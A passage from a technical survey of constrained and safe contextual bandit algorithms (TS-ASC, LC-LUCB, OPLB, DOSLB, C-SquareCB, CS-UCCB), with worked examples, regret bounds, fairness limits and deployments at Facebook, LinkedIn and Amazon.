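A is available almost from the start, so TS-ASC avoids the permanent exclusion that a strict per-round test can cause. But C also passes in 59% of rounds. If C has the highest reward, TS-ASC will play it and can learn that it is infeasible only from the results, which in the upload service means from failed uploads. If those results average 0.30, C's chance of passing falls to about 22% after 100 further plays and to about 0.2% after 500.

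TS-ASC draws a new model in every round, so an infeasible action with a 1% chance of passing in each round passes about 100 times in 10,000 rounds. The confidence ellipsoid avoids this because its failure probability δ covers all rounds together.

Daulton and colleagues suggest running TS-ASC with a smaller α than the company would tolerate. This remedy is crude. The last column of the table shows that lowering α to zero reduces C's chance of passing to 36%, but it also reduces B's to 16%, even though B is feasible and the learner has measured it well. A smaller α raises the floor equally for every action, whereas a confidence margin is wider for actions with little data.

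They don't prove that TS-ASC meets the constraint, but they expect its estimates of the protected metric to become accurate eventually if the two metrics are correlated. Correlation may not be necessary, since the learner observes both metrics whenever it plays an action. It can find out that C is infeasible by playing C, even if the protected metric can't be predicted from the rewards. In their simulation, they drew the weights for the two metrics independently, and TS-ASC still learned to satisfy the constraint most of the time.

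Methods with proofs combine the draw with confidence bounds. *Safe Linear Thompson Sampling with Side Information* (2019) draws a model only for the reward and builds the feasible set from a full confidence region. Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee (2025), in *Thompson Sampling for Constrained Bandits*, adapt CLUCB, which has a cumulative constraint on the reward. Their algorithm picks a candidate with drawn weights, then subtracts confidence margins from the drawn values before the safety test. The test as printed subtracts margins only for earlier plays, but it also needs one for the new candidate, because otherwise the first candidate would be tested with no margin. Because of the extra caution, their bound on the number of baseline plays grows as log² T, while CLUCB's does not grow with T.

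*Constrained Linear Thompson Sampling* (Gangrade and Saligrama, 2025) samples both the reward and the constraints, but its limits are fixed numbers instead of fractions of a baseline's performance. A sample can leave no feasible action or make an unsafe action look best. One of the paper's algorithms prevents violations by moving the chosen action towards a known safe one. Two others don't need a known safe action, but guarantee only that the total violation grows roughly as √T.

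### The simulation

Daulton and colleagues adapted the simulation that Kazerouni and colleagues had used for CLUCB, again with 100 actions and four features. Both metrics were linear in the features, with a noise standard deviation of 0.1. As the baseline, they picked the action that ranked 20th on the protected metric among the 30 actions with the highest reward. They also ensured that some infeasible action had a higher reward than every feasible one, so that the constraint would matter.

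They compared TS-ASC on 1,000 problems with two versions of CLUCB2, Kazerouni and colleagues' method for unknown baselines, modified to constrain the second metric. One version enforced the constraint cumulatively and the other in every round.

| | TS-ASC | CLUCB2, cumulative | CLUCB2, per-round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret | Far lower than the baseline's | Far lower than the baseline's | Close to the baseline's |
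| Per-round violations | Occasional, mostly early | More than 40% of rounds at larger α | None |

The cumulative version keeps violating the per-round floor even as it learns. With a single metric, these violations fade as the learner settles on the best action. Here, the best action for the main metric may always fall below the floor on the protected one, and the learner can keep choosing it by offsetting the shortfall with surplus from other rounds.

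Suppose that on the slow connection from the upload example, 360p uploads succeed 90% of the time and each success earns 0.9. A learner could upload 58% of the videos at 720p and the rest at 360p. The average success rate would be 0.58 × 70% + 0.42 × 90% = 78.4%, which exactly meets the floor. This mixture earns 0.95 per upload, compared with 0.80 for always using 480p and 0.81 for always using 360p. Because the mixture earns more and still meets the floor on average, the learner can keep using it indefinitely, with 58% of uploads below the per-round floor. Daulton and colleagues plot one run in which the cumulative version settled on a mixture of feasible and infeasible actions, while TS-ASC quickly settled on one feasible action. The cumulative version had lower regret in that comparison.

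The per-round version hardly left the baseline, partly because it had no safe way to explore. The baseline was the same action in every round, so playing it gave the learner very little information about the other actions. CLUCB2's separate bounds also made the safety test stricter than necessary. A baseline that varied with the context might have helped.

The test was relatively easy for TS-ASC because 19 of the 30 actions with the highest reward were also better than the baseline on the protected metric. In the last 100 rounds, the protected metric under TS-ASC averaged 22% above the baseline's at α = 0.1 and 31% above it at α = 0.0001. Violations would probably be more common if most of the high-reward actions were just below the floor. The simulation also did not vary the context, so it did not test whether TS-ASC can find a different feasible set for each context.

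### Results from the upload service

Contexts did vary in the production study. Facebook's service handled millions of uploads a day, and the algorithm chose among four video qualities (360p, 480p, 720p and 1080p). The context had 39 features, including the device model, the type and speed of the connection, the country, and the video's file size and resolution. The quality of a successful upload is known in advance, so the learner had to predict only whether an upload would succeed. It used a small neural network, whose outputs fed a Bayesian model that supplied the posterior. Daulton and colleagues trained the network first and then kept it fixed, so draws from the posterior did not reflect uncertainty about the network.

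They also had to decide how much to reward higher quality. A failed upload had a reward of 0, and a successful one at 360p had a reward of 1. Moving up to 480p added at most 0.05, to 720p at most another 0.04, and to 1080p at most another 0.03. They tuned these amounts together with α, which could range from 0 to 0.06, to maximise the share of 1080p videos that users uploaded at 1080p while keeping the average success rate at least as high as the production policy's.

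The researchers tested each combination of settings in an A/B test on live traffic. Because such tests are slow and noisy, they used Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next settings to test. Every policy that used plain Thompson sampling reduced reliability. With TS-ASC, many settings improved both quality and reliability over the production policy. This is possible if the production policy set upload quality too high on some connections and too low on others.

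When α was close to zero, reliability did not fall however much a 1080p upload was worth. At higher values of α, a larger reward for 1080p increased quality and reduced reliability. The reward formula helps to explain this pattern, because it already penalises failure. Write R(a) for what a successful upload at quality a earns. Under the drawn model, plain Thompson sampling prefers a to b only if

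c̃(x, a) ≥ c̃(x, b) · R(b) / R(a).

At the largest steps, a successful upload earns 1.09 at 720p and 1.12 at 1080p. The learner will move from 720p to 1080p only if the predicted success rate falls by no more than 2.7% in relative terms, since 1.09/1.12 is 0.973. If α is above 2.7%, the filter never blocks that move. With these rewards, plain Thompson sampling would have rejected 720p on the slow connection in the invented example even without the filter, because 0.70 × 1.09 is less than 0.80 × 1.05. The filter matters when α is smaller than the relative drop in success rate that the higher reward can offset.

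The A/B tests measured average reliability over all uploads, although the constraint is supposed to hold for each one. If the success rate fell by 10 points for 1% of uploads and rose by 0.2 points for the rest, the average would still rise by 0.1 points and the settings would pass. The filter should prevent a loss of that size if the model predicts it, but predictions are likely to be worst for rare devices and networks. Daulton and colleagues did not break down the results by device, connection or country. The study therefore shows that TS-ASC can protect average reliability in a live service, but not that it protected each group of users.

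### The fairness argument and its limit

Daulton and colleagues chose a per-round constraint for fairness, because a cumulative constraint lets gains for some users offset losses for others. In the upload service, a policy could have kept reliability unchanged for low-quality videos and reduced it for high-quality ones. A floor in every context prevents this if the learner's predictions are correct.

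The constraint compares each user's outcome with what the baseline would have given that user, so it preserves any unfairness in the baseline. In the upload example, the baseline succeeds for 95% of uploads on fast connections and 80% on slow ones. A policy can satisfy the constraint without narrowing this gap.

Daulton and colleagues acknowledge this limit but add that the constraint will not make existing inequities worse by more than α. Each group can lose at most α relative to its own baseline, but the gap between groups can grow by more than that because nothing limits how much the better-served group can gain. If success rose to 99% on fast connections and fell to 78.4% on slow ones, every upload would meet its floor, but the gap would widen from 15 points to 20.6. A company that cares about the gap would need a separate constraint on it.

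The floor also may not protect a group of users that the features don't distinguish. Suppose half of the users on slow connections are at home and half are on trains, but the features do not record which. The baseline succeeds for 85% of uploads from homes and 75% from trains, an average of 80%. If a new quality keeps the success rate at 85% for homes but reduces it to 72% for trains, the average is 78.5% and it passes, even though users on trains lose 4% of their successful uploads, twice the tolerance.

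### Deployments documented in 2026

LinkedIn has documented two recent systems that combine Thompson sampling with constraints. *BanditLP* (Nguyen, Zelditch and colleagues, 2026) describes one that the company uses for email marketing. A neural network with Thompson sampling predicts several outcomes of each possible action, and a large linear program then chooses actions subject to constraints.

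*From Prediction to Incrementality* (2026) describes a system that decides which marketing campaigns to show each LinkedIn member. It uses Thompson sampling to estimate how much difference each campaign would make to a member, and an optimiser then assigns the campaigns under global guardrails. These guardrails apply to the whole population, so they do not set a floor for each member the way TS-ASC does for each upload. LinkedIn compared the system with its existing targeting in an eight-week A/B test on Feed marketing traffic, with half of the members in each arm.

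Amazon researchers have developed a method for product experiments that is closer to TS-ASC, although their published evidence comes from simulations. Like TS-ASC, *TSMOO* (Kalagarla, Liu and colleagues, 2026) builds a feasible set from each posterior draw and selects the action in it with the best primary metric. Its actions are whole treatments, such as a new web page design, and it is meant to find one treatment to launch for everybody, so the feasible set does not depend on the context. It repeats the draw a million times and uses the results to divide the next day's traffic among the treatments.

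To qualify for launch, a treatment must have at least a 66% probability of beating the current version on every metric. This is stricter than a floor slightly below the baseline. If no treatment qualifies in a draw, the method selects the one that comes closest. The requirement applies only to the launch decision, so it does not protect users who see the other treatments during the experiment.

Kalagarla and colleagues tested the method on resampled data from a real experiment with 12 treatments and two revenue metrics. When three treatments qualified, the method's top three recommendations included at least one of them in 92% to 94% of runs. The rate fell to between 64% and 66% when the simulation included novelty effects, in which users' early reactions differ from their later behaviour.

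## A separate unknown cost and one known safe action

TS-ASC protects a second metric, but nobody has proved that it stays within the limit. *Stochastic Bandits with Linear Constraints* (Pacchiano, Bartlett and colleagues, 2020) introduced an algorithm with such a proof, OPLB (optimistic-pessimistic linear bandit), which limits the average cost of a randomised choice. *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints* (Pacchiano and colleagues) tightened OPLB's regret bound and added a second algorithm, LC-LUCB, which limits the cost of each action.

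In both papers an action with feature vector φ has an expected reward ⟨φ, θ*⟩ and an expected cost ⟨φ, μ*⟩. The learner knows neither weight vector and observes a noisy reward and a noisy cost after each play. The true feasible set in a round contains the available actions with

⟨φ, μ*⟩ ≤ τ,

where τ is a known limit. Regret compares the learner with the best action in this set, or in OPLB's case with the best randomised choice whose average cost is at most τ. One safe action φ₀ is available in every round, and the learner knows its cost c₀, which is below τ, and its reward r₀. The slack is s = τ − c₀.

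### Why one action has to be known in advance

The guarantee has to hold in the first round, when the learner has no data. Without prior knowledge, any action could exceed the limit under some possible μ*, so the learner must know in advance that at least one action is safe.

That knowledge can come from a company's records of its current policy or from the model. *Safe Linear Thompson Sampling with Side Information* assumes that the action set contains the zero vector, which has zero cost in a linear model. Its proof also requires the set to contain every action within a distance τ/S of zero, where S bounds the length of μ*. None of these actions can have a cost above τ, so the learner can try any of them from the start.

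### Turning a baseline into a cost limit

A floor relative to a baseline fits this form if cost means the shortfall of the protected metric from 1. Suppose the baseline's metric is m and the company will give up at most a fraction α of it. Then

c₀ = 1 − m, τ = 1 − (1 − α)m, and s = τ − c₀ = αm.

If we read the numbers in the four-action example as values of the protected metric, b has a cost of 0.50, the limit is 0.55 and the slack is 0.05. For uploads on slow connections, where the baseline succeeds 80% of the time and α is 0.02, the slack is only 0.016.

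In both papers, the safe action and the limit are the same in every round, while the upload service has a different baseline and floor for each context. The safety argument below applies to each round separately, so it should still hold if we replace s with the smallest slack across contexts.

If the company does not know m, it does not know τ either. Pacchiano and colleagues handle an unknown c₀ by first playing the safe action for a number of rounds that grows as 1/s², but they still assume τ is known. With a relative floor, the learner would need something like the joint test from the previous case on reward floors, which compares an action directly with the baseline.

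### Cautious about cost, optimistic about reward

In each round, LC-LUCB does the following:

1. It estimates both weight vectors by least squares. The known cost c₀ already fixes the cost weights in the direction of φ₀, so it estimates them only in the remaining directions.
2. For each action, it computes the worst-case cost. This is the known cost of the part of φ that points along φ₀, plus the estimated cost of the rest, plus the usual margin.
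3. It keeps the actions whose worst-case cost is at most τ. These are the estimated feasible set.
4. It plays the action in this set with the highest optimistic reward, which is the estimated reward plus k times the usual margin, for some k above 1.

Because of step 1, the safe action's worst-case cost is exactly c₀, so it always passes the test. In SCLTS, even the baseline fails it at first. LC-LUCB also uses the restriction on the weights, which CLUCB does not.

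The analysis of LC-LUCB requires that the learner can blend the safe action with any other action in any proportion, as a doctor can give part of a dose. This is weaker than requiring a convex set, because the other actions need not blend with each other. The calculation is easy if the action set is a limited number of lines running out from φ₀. The learner finds the furthest point on each line that passes the cost test. The optimistic reward is convex, so its maximum between φ₀ and that point is at one of the two ends, and the learner only has to compare those.

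### Why the wider reward margin is enough

An ordinary optimistic algorithm relies on the best action always being available. Here the best feasible action φ* may fail the cost test for a long time, and the factor k keeps the learner from settling on a worse action as a result.

Write w for the margin on the cost of φ*, and Δ for how much more φ* earns than φ₀. If φ* passes the test, there is nothing to prove. If it fails:

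1. The true cost of φ* is at most τ. The estimate can be too high by w, and the test adds another w, so its worst-case cost is at most τ + 2w.
2. The worst-case cost of the blend γφ* + (1 − γ)φ₀ is the weighted average of that figure and c₀. The blend therefore passes with γ = s/(s + 2w).
3. The blend earns (1 − γ)Δ less than φ*.
4. The same plays supply the reward and cost data, so the margin on the blend's reward is at least γw. With the factor k, its optimistic reward is at least (k − 1)γw above its true reward.
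5. The optimistic reward makes up for the loss in step 3 if (k − 1)γw ≥ (1 − γ)Δ. Since (1 − γ)/γ = 2w/s, this simplifies to k ≥ 1 + 2Δ/s.

The margin w cancels, so the same k works in every round, however much data the learner has. Rewards are at most 1, so Δ is at most 1 − r₀, and the learner can set k = 1 + 2(1 − r₀)/s.

Suppose the safe action has reward 0.50 and cost 0.50, the cost limit is 0.55, and the best action has reward 0.80 and cost 0.55. The margin is 0.20 and the cost estimate is 0.20 too high, so the best action's worst-case cost is 0.95. A blend of the two actions can therefore give the best action a weight of at most γ = 1/9, for a reward of 0.533. With k = 1 + 2 × 0.30/0.05 = 13, the extra margin adds 12 × 0.20/9 = 0.267 and raises the optimistic reward to 0.80.

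The learner plays a different action from this blend only if that action's optimistic reward is at least as high. The regret in each round is therefore no more than the error in the chosen action's optimistic reward. That error is at most k + 1 times the ordinary margin, and the sum of the ordinary margins over T rounds grows as d√T, ignoring logarithmic factors.

### What a smaller tolerance does to regret

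OPLB's original regret bound was of order d√T/(τ − c₀), and the 2024 version is of order

(1 + (1 − r₀)/(τ − c₀)) · d√T.

The later bound takes into account that a good baseline leaves less to lose. With s = αm, both grow as 1/α. For a baseline with m = 0.5 and r₀ = 0.5, the factors are:

| Tolerance α | Slack | k in the 2020 paper | k in the 2024 paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.10 | 21 | 11 |
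| 0.10 | 0.05 | 41 | 21 |
| 0.05 | 0.025 | 81 | 41 |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 401 | 201 |

A company can use a smaller k if it knows an upper bound on how much any action could outperform the baseline. For example, if no alternative earns more than 0.12 above the baseline, the derivation above requires only k = 1 + 2 × 0.12/0.05 = 5.8 at a tolerance of 0.1.

Under the cumulative constraint, CLUCB's extra regret from safety does not grow with T, but here the slack multiplies the main term, so the upper bound on that extra regret grows with √T. With several protected metrics, the smallest slack sets k, so one tight limit is enough to slow all learning.

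### The lower bound

Pacchiano and colleagues prove that for any algorithm there is a problem on which its regret is at least

max { d√T / (8e²), (1 − r₀) / (21(τ − c₀)²) },

provided that T is large enough. The first term applies to unconstrained linear bandits too. The second comes from an action that may or may not be feasible.

In the proof's problem, with r₀ = 0.5 and a slack of 0.05, the safe action earns 0.50 and costs 0.50, against a limit of 0.55. A second action earns 1.00 and costs 0.65, and a third earns 0.71 and costs either 0.65 or 0.50. The learner may randomise, and the limit applies to the average cost. If the third action costs 0.65, the best plan is to play the second action one third of the time and the safe action otherwise, for an average reward of 0.67. If the third action costs 0.50, the best plan is to play it two thirds of the time and the second action otherwise,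 for an average reward of 0.81. The published proof omits this mixture and treats always playing the third action, which earns 0.71, as the best plan. This error does not affect the result, because a learner that plays the safe action at least half the time loses at least 0.11 per round either way.

The learner has to try the third action to find out. The two possible costs differ by three times the slack, so telling them apart takes at least 1/(9s²) trials, or about 44. If the action turns out to cost 0.65, each of those trials loses 0.29 relative to the best plan, because it uses up some of the allowed cost that the learner could have used for the second action. The total loss is about 13, slightly more than the theorem's 9.5 for these values.

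Dividing the slack by 10 multiplies this loss by 100. If the slack shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, the unavoidable regret grows in proportion to T, and learning is impossible in the worst case. The theorem applies from about 8,700 rounds at a slack of 0.05, and from about 870,000 rounds at a slack of 0.005.

The lower bound does not settle whether the slack has to multiply √T, because it is also consistent with a one-off regret term of order 1/s², as in the cumulative case. Pacchiano and colleagues leave open whether the square is the right power.

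### A limit on the average of a random choice

LC-LUCB cannot help a company whose actions do not blend. OPLB can, because it applies the limit to the learner's randomised policy π:

average of ⟨φ, μ*⟩ over φ drawn from π ≤ τ.

Papers call this a constraint in expectation, where the expectation is only over the learner's own draw. The guarantee still depends on the confidence set containing μ*, which it does with probability at least 1 − δ.

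The estimated feasible set now contains policies instead of actions. The rest of the method is the same as in LC-LUCB, including the proof, in which a mixture with the safe action replaces the blend. Finding the best policy can be very hard in the general linear case. For K separate actions it is easy, and Pacchiano, Bartlett and colleagues call this version OPB. It solves a linear program in which the unknowns are the probabilities of the actions, and some solution always uses at most two of them. With worst-case costs u₁ below τ and u₂ above it, the second action gets probability

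(τ − u₁) / (u₂ − u₁).

In the four-action example, A's worst-case value is 0.41, so its worst-case cost is 0.59. The learner can therefore play A with probability (0.55 − 0.50)/(0.59 − 0.50), or about 0.55, and b otherwise. The worst-case average value is then at the floor of 0.45.

| Action | Worst-case value | Highest probability now, with b otherwise | Highest probability once its true value is known |
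|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.41 | 0.55 | 1 |
| B | 0.46 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.25 |

If the learner plays A as often as this rule allows, and A's estimate stays at 0.61, it needs about 170 rounds to collect the 127 further trials A requires. After that, it can play A in every round. The strict per-round test would have excluded A forever.

Because the choice is randomised, a visitor may receive an action worth less than the floor. More data rules this out for A but raises the share of visitors who can get C. If C's reward is high enough, the best policy includes it permanently. *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints* (2024) describes constraints that hold with high probability as an improvement on constraints in expectation. The high-probability guarantee is stricter but covers fewer problems, because it needs actions that can be blended.

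For OPB, the 2024 paper sets the margin of an untried action to zero, which would leave that action's first trial unprotected. Since costs lie between 0 and 1, it is safe to start each untried action with a worst-case cost of 1.

OPB's regret bound is of order √(KT)/s, but its constants are large. With four actions, a slack of 0.05, r₀ = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the explicit bound in the 2024 paper is about 100,000 after 10,000 rounds. Playing the baseline in every round would give a regret of at most 5,000. OPB's bound becomes smaller than the baseline's maximum regret only after nearly six million rounds.

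### Simulations of both versions

Pacchiano and colleagues tested OPB on four actions with mean rewards of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7 and mean costs of 0, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.2. The first was the safe action. They lowered the cost limit from 0.8 to 0.2 and averaged 10 runs at each setting. OPB stayed within the limit and reached the best reward, but its regret grew as the limit fell. The fourth action has the highest reward and is feasible at every limit they tried, so the best achievable reward was always 0.7 and the additional regret came from slower learning.

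They compared LC-LUCB with Safe-LTS, the algorithm of *Safe Linear Thompson Sampling with Side Information*, on problems with 3, 5 and 10 features and cost limits of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. LC-LUCB had lower regret in every case, and both algorithms stayed within the limit. In the 10-feature problem, the action with the highest reward has a cost of 0.42, so only the limit of 0.2 rules it out. In a second experiment, they drew the weights and the limit at random, with all actions in a ball around the safe one, and LC-LUCB again had lower regret. The tests are small, with 10 runs per setting, and the results appear only as curves.

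### Exploring first and committing later

Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis (2019) studied an earlier form of the problem in *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints*. Their algorithm, Safe-LUCB, begins with a pure exploration phase among actions already known to be safe. It then uses the data to estimate a larger feasible set and chooses actions optimistically within it.

The cost in their model is φᵀBθ*, where B is a known matrix and θ* is the same weight vector that determines the reward. As *Directional Optimism for Safe Linear Bandits* (2023) points out, the learner gets no feedback on the constraint, so it has to infer costs from rewards. Playing an action can reveal a lot about its reward but little about its cost, because the two depend on θ* in different directions. This is a reason to explore in all directions first. It also explains why the LC-LUCB proof, which relies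 on reward and cost margins shrinking together, does not carry over to this model in general.

Safe-LUCB's regret bound is of order T^(2/3), compared with √T for LC-LUCB. Ignoring constants, these are 464 and 100 over 10,000 rounds. A rough calculation shows where the exponent 2/3 comes from. If the learner explores for N rounds, it loses reward of order N and ends up with estimates accurate to about 1/√N. If the best action lies exactly at the limit, the learner has to stay about 1/√N away from it for the remaining rounds, losing about T/√N more. The total loss is smallest when N is about T^(2/3). LC-LUCB avoids this trade-off because it keeps learning about costs while it earns rewards.

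### Admitting every action that might be feasible

*Doubly-Optimistic Play for Safe Linear Bandits* (Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama, 2022) drops the requirement that every action be safe. Its algorithm, DOSLB, needs no known safe action and admits an action if its cost is within the limit for at least one weight vector in the confidence set. In the four-action example, this is the test on upper bounds, which accepts A and C as well as b and B. DOSLB then picks the admitted action with the highest optimistic reward.

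Instead of preventing violations, Chen and colleagues bound their total:

Σₜ max(0, cost of the action in round t − τ).

This constraint is stricter than a cumulative one because a low-cost action in one round does not offset a high-cost action in another. They define regret in the same way, and an unsafe action with a high reward does not reduce it.

With a continuous action set and mild technical conditions, DOSLB's regret grows as log² T and its total violation roughly as √T. Chen and colleagues also show that no algorithm can keep both below order √T on every problem. Their example amounts to finding the largest tolerable dose, which is one of two values a distance κ apart. Telling them apart takes about 1/κ² rounds. In each of these, a low dose loses about κ in reward if the higher value is correct, and a high dose violates the limit by about κ if the lower value is correct. With κ =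 1/√T, this continues for about T rounds, so the total is of order √T, which a cautious algorithm incurs as regret and DOSLB as violations.

The dilemma disappears when the actions are separate, because the learner then only has to sort a finite list. Regret and violations both grow as log² T divided by the smallest gap between a bad action and the best one. This can still mean many violations. Suppose C has the highest reward in the four-action example, and new trials of it average 0.30. With β fixed at 3, the learner plays C about 540 more times before C's upper bound falls below the floor. Each play falls short of the floor by 0.15 on average, for a total shortfall of about 80.

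Chen and colleagues compared DOSLB with Safe-LTS on a problem with reward x₁ + 2x₂ and a hidden limit of x₂ ≤ 0.5. The best feasible point, (1, 0.5), earned 2. Over 10,000 rounds and 30 runs, Safe-LTS never broke the limit, but its average regret was more than 7,000, about 35% of the achievable reward. It was still choosing values of x₂ around 0.2 on average. DOSLB's regret was close to zero and its total violation was about 800, so x₂ exceeded its limit by an average of 0.08 per round, or 16% of the limit. By these figures, DOSLB's violation was about nine times smaller than Safe-LTS's regret, rather than almost four times smaller as Chen and colleagues state, and the two totals are in different units in any case.

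DOSLB also needs a lot of computation when the actions are continuous. The simulated version solves (2d)^(U+1) optimisation problems per round for d features and U unknown constraints. That is 16 in the paper's example, but it would be 6,084 with the upload service's 39 features and one constraint.

Chen and colleagues defend small violations because experts set limits with a margin for error and a slightly higher dose has nearly the same effect. This argument is reasonable for a load limit on a machine part but weaker for a floor relative to a baseline, where α already sets how much the company is willing to lose. They also accept occasional large violations as harmless to a system's long-run operation, but in a drug trial each one would mean that a patient received an unsafe dose.

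## Feasible sets from neural networks and regression models

Most of the methods so far, including CLUCB by Kazerouni and colleagues, rely on the linear model, which gives them a confidence ellipsoid and a simple formula for the worst case over it. A neural network's prediction is not linear in its weights, so the weights that fit the data don't form a simple shape, and there is no general formula for the worst case over them.

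Neural UCB builds an ellipsoid using the gradient of the network's output as the feature vector. In *Conservative Contextual Bandits*, Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee (2025) chose not to adapt this method because earlier work showed that its regret bound can grow linearly with the number of rounds. They start from the total prediction error of a regression model instead.

### Turning regression error into a safety test

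Deb and colleagues work with costs between 0 and 1. Write h(x, a) for the expected cost of action a in context x. Their version of the cumulative constraint is

Σᵢ h(xᵢ, aᵢ) ≤ (1 + α) · Σᵢ h(xᵢ, bᵢ), summed over rounds 1 to t, for every t.

The same α can set a very different tolerance when the constraint is on cost instead of reward. If a baseline's uploads succeed 95% of the time, its cost is 0.05, and α = 0.1 allows a cost of 0.055, or a success rate of 94.5%. The reward version with the same α would allow 85.5%. In the four-action example the two versions are equivalent, because the baseline's reward and cost are both 0.50.

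Their first algorithm, C-SquareCB, assumes that the learner knows the baseline's expected costs, although an unbiased estimate can replace them. In each round it does the following:

1. A regression model, such as a neural network, predicts the cost of each of the K actions.
2. Each action gets a probability of 1/(K + γ · gap), where the gap is the difference between its predicted cost and the lowest one. The action with the lowest prediction gets the remaining probability. This rule is called inverse gap weighting.
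3. The learner draws a candidate from these probabilities.
4. If the candidate passes a safety test, the learner plays it and updates the model. Otherwise it plays the baseline and leaves the model unchanged.

In the four-action example, the predicted costs are 0.39 for A, 0.50 for b, 0.51 for B and 0.53 for C. With γ = 100, the learner draws A 82% of the time and each of the others about 6% of the time. γ grows with the number of candidates played, so the learner explores less over time.

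The candidate passes the test if

The algorithm plays the candidate action in round t only if (its predicted cost) + (predicted cost of earlier candidate rounds) + (known cost of baseline rounds) + 16√( m · (Reg + log(4/δ)) ) ≤ (1 + α) · (baseline's total cost over rounds 1 to t).

m is the number of earlier candidate rounds, and Reg bounds how far the model's total squared error can exceed that of the best function in its class. For each earlier candidate round, the learner averages the model's predictions, weighted by the action probabilities it used in that round. *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* instead sums the rewards received. Deb and colleagues considered summing the costs incurred, but could not then bound the number of baseline plays.

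If the class contains the true cost function, a small Reg implies that the squared differences between predicted and true costs have a small sum U. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the differences themselves then add up to at most √(mU) over m candidate rounds. This bound serves the same purpose as the ellipsoid. With U = 25 and 10,000 candidate rounds, the total error is at most 500, or an average of 0.05 per round.

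This limits the total, but any one prediction could still be wrong by 1. The method therefore suits a cumulative constraint, but it can't certify individual actions, which a floor in every round would require. Deb and colleagues leave that case to future work.

The estimated feasible set is also unusual because the margin is the same for every action, so the set contains every action whose predicted cost is below one threshold. The test treats B and C almost alike because their predicted costs are almost the same, although the learner has measured B well and C badly.

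As printed, the test also applies no margin to the first candidate, because m counts only earlier candidates and the margin is zero when m is zero. In the four-action example, C's predicted cost of 0.53 is below the limit of 0.55, so C would pass in round 1 and violate the constraint with its true cost of 0.70. Counting the new candidate in m would fix this.

### The price of a margin on the total

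With δ = 0.05 and Reg = 1 (the smallest value the theory allows), the margin is about 37√m. After playing A once, the learner would have to play b about 740 times before it could try A again. If A were always the candidate and its predicted cost stayed at 0.39, the learner would play b about 43,000 times before A's savings exceeded the margin.

The number of baseline plays stays limited for the same reason as in CLUCB: the margin grows as a square root and the savings grow linearly. With y for the baseline's lowest cost and Δ for its smallest gap to the best action, the limit is of order

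K · (Reg + log(8/δ)) / [ αy(Δ + αy) ].

The candidate rounds add regret of order √(KT · Reg), plus a similar term for the failure probability. The limit on baseline plays grows with Reg, which is of order log T for the networks in the theorems, whereas CLUCB's limit does not grow with T.

A second algorithm, C-FastCB, trains the model on a logarithmic loss and explores less when the lowest predicted cost is close to zero. The main term of its regret is of order √(K · L*) up to logarithmic factors, where L* is the total cost of the best policy. If the best policy has a cost of 0.01 per round, L* is 50 after T = 5,000 rounds, and √L* is a tenth of √T.

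Neither algorithm needs much computation. For each context, the learner runs the network once per action and updates a few running totals.

### Experiments on classification data

Deb and colleagues tested both algorithms on public datasets from OpenML, including covertype, mushroom and shuttle. They turned each classification task into a bandit problem by treating the classes as actions. The correct class had a loss of 0.01 and every other class had a loss of 1, and the learner received only the loss for the class it chose. The baseline always chose the same class.

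C-SquareCB and C-FastCB both used a two-layer network of width 100. Both had lower regret than CLUCB over 5,000 rounds, averaged over 10 runs, and C-FastCB did better than C-SquareCB on some datasets. These results are good evidence that a network can help when costs are far from linear, though the researchers tuned the exploration parameter over seven values.

In a separate comparison over 100 runs, with α between 0.02 and 0.10, they counted constraint violations with and without the safety test. They report that the versions with the test satisfied the constraint. How hard the constraint is to satisfy depends on the dataset. With ten equally common classes, a baseline that always picks the same class has an average cost of 0.90. At α = 0.1 the limit is 0.99, which almost any policy would meet.

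The theory gives little support at this scale. The baseline is correct in some contexts, so y is 0.01 and Δ is zero. At α = 0.1, the bound on the number of baseline plays is a million times K · (Reg + log(8/δ)), ignoring constant factors. On a dataset with two equally common classes, the printed margin would allow fewer than 100 candidates in 5,000 rounds, even if every candidate were correct. Regret flattened within those 5,000 rounds, so the experiments probably used a smaller margin.

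### Keeping every cost function that fits the data

To certify a choice in a given context, a learner needs a worst case for that context. *Eluder-Dimension-Free Regret for Stage-Wise Constrained Contextual Bandits via Offline Regression* (Hu, Simchi-Levi and Azizan, 2026) obtains one by replacing the ellipsoid with a set of functions. As in OPLB, the learner knows the cost of one safe action, and the average cost of its random choice in each context must not exceed a known limit τ.

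Their algorithm, CS-UCCB, starts with a class of possible cost functions. In each round it fits a cost function ĉ to all past data and keeps

S = { c in the class : Σᵢ (c(xᵢ, aᵢ) − ĉ(xᵢ, aᵢ))² ≤ B }.

B is a known limit on the total squared difference between the fitted and true cost functions at the past data points. If this limit holds, S contains the true cost function. For linear functions fitted by least squares, S is the usual ellipsoid, apart from the penalty term.

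For a new context x and action probabilities p, the worst-case cost is the highest average cost that any function in S predicts:

V(x, p) = max over c in S of Σₐ p(a) · c(x, a).

The estimated feasible set contains every p with V(x, p) ≤ τ. The safe action always belongs to it, so the learner needs no separate exploration phase. Within the set, the learner maximises predicted reward plus two bonuses, one for actions to which it has usually assigned low probability in this context and one for actions with uncertain costs. The second bonus serves the same purpose as the wider reward margin in LC-LUCB.

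The theory requires offline regression, which fits one function to all the recorded data and evaluates it on that same data. C-SquareCB uses online regression, in which each prediction is evaluated as it was made, before the outcome was observed.

### Two actions and an uncertain cost

Hu and colleagues consider a problem with two actions and a cost limit of τ = 1/4. The safe action has cost 0 and reward 1/2. The risky action has a cost between 7/16 and 9/16 that depends on a context x between −1 and 1. This cost is 1/2 plus an infinite sum of cosines in x with unknown weights. The risky action's reward is higher than the safe action's when x is above an unknown threshold and lower when x is below it.

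If the learner plays the risky action with probability p, the average cost is p times that action's cost. Writing c̄(x) for its worst-case cost, the allowed probabilities are

0 ≤ p ≤ 1 / (4 · c̄(x)).

| Worst-case cost | Highest allowed probability |
|---|---|
| 9/16 (no data) | 0.444 |
| 1/2 | 0.500 |
| 7/16 (lowest possible) | 0.571 |

The learner's score is linear in p, so it plays the risky action either with probability zero or with the highest allowed probability. If the true cost in a context is 7/16, the starting probability of 0.444 uses 0.194 of the permitted 0.25. More data can raise this probability toward 0.571, which would use the full 0.25.

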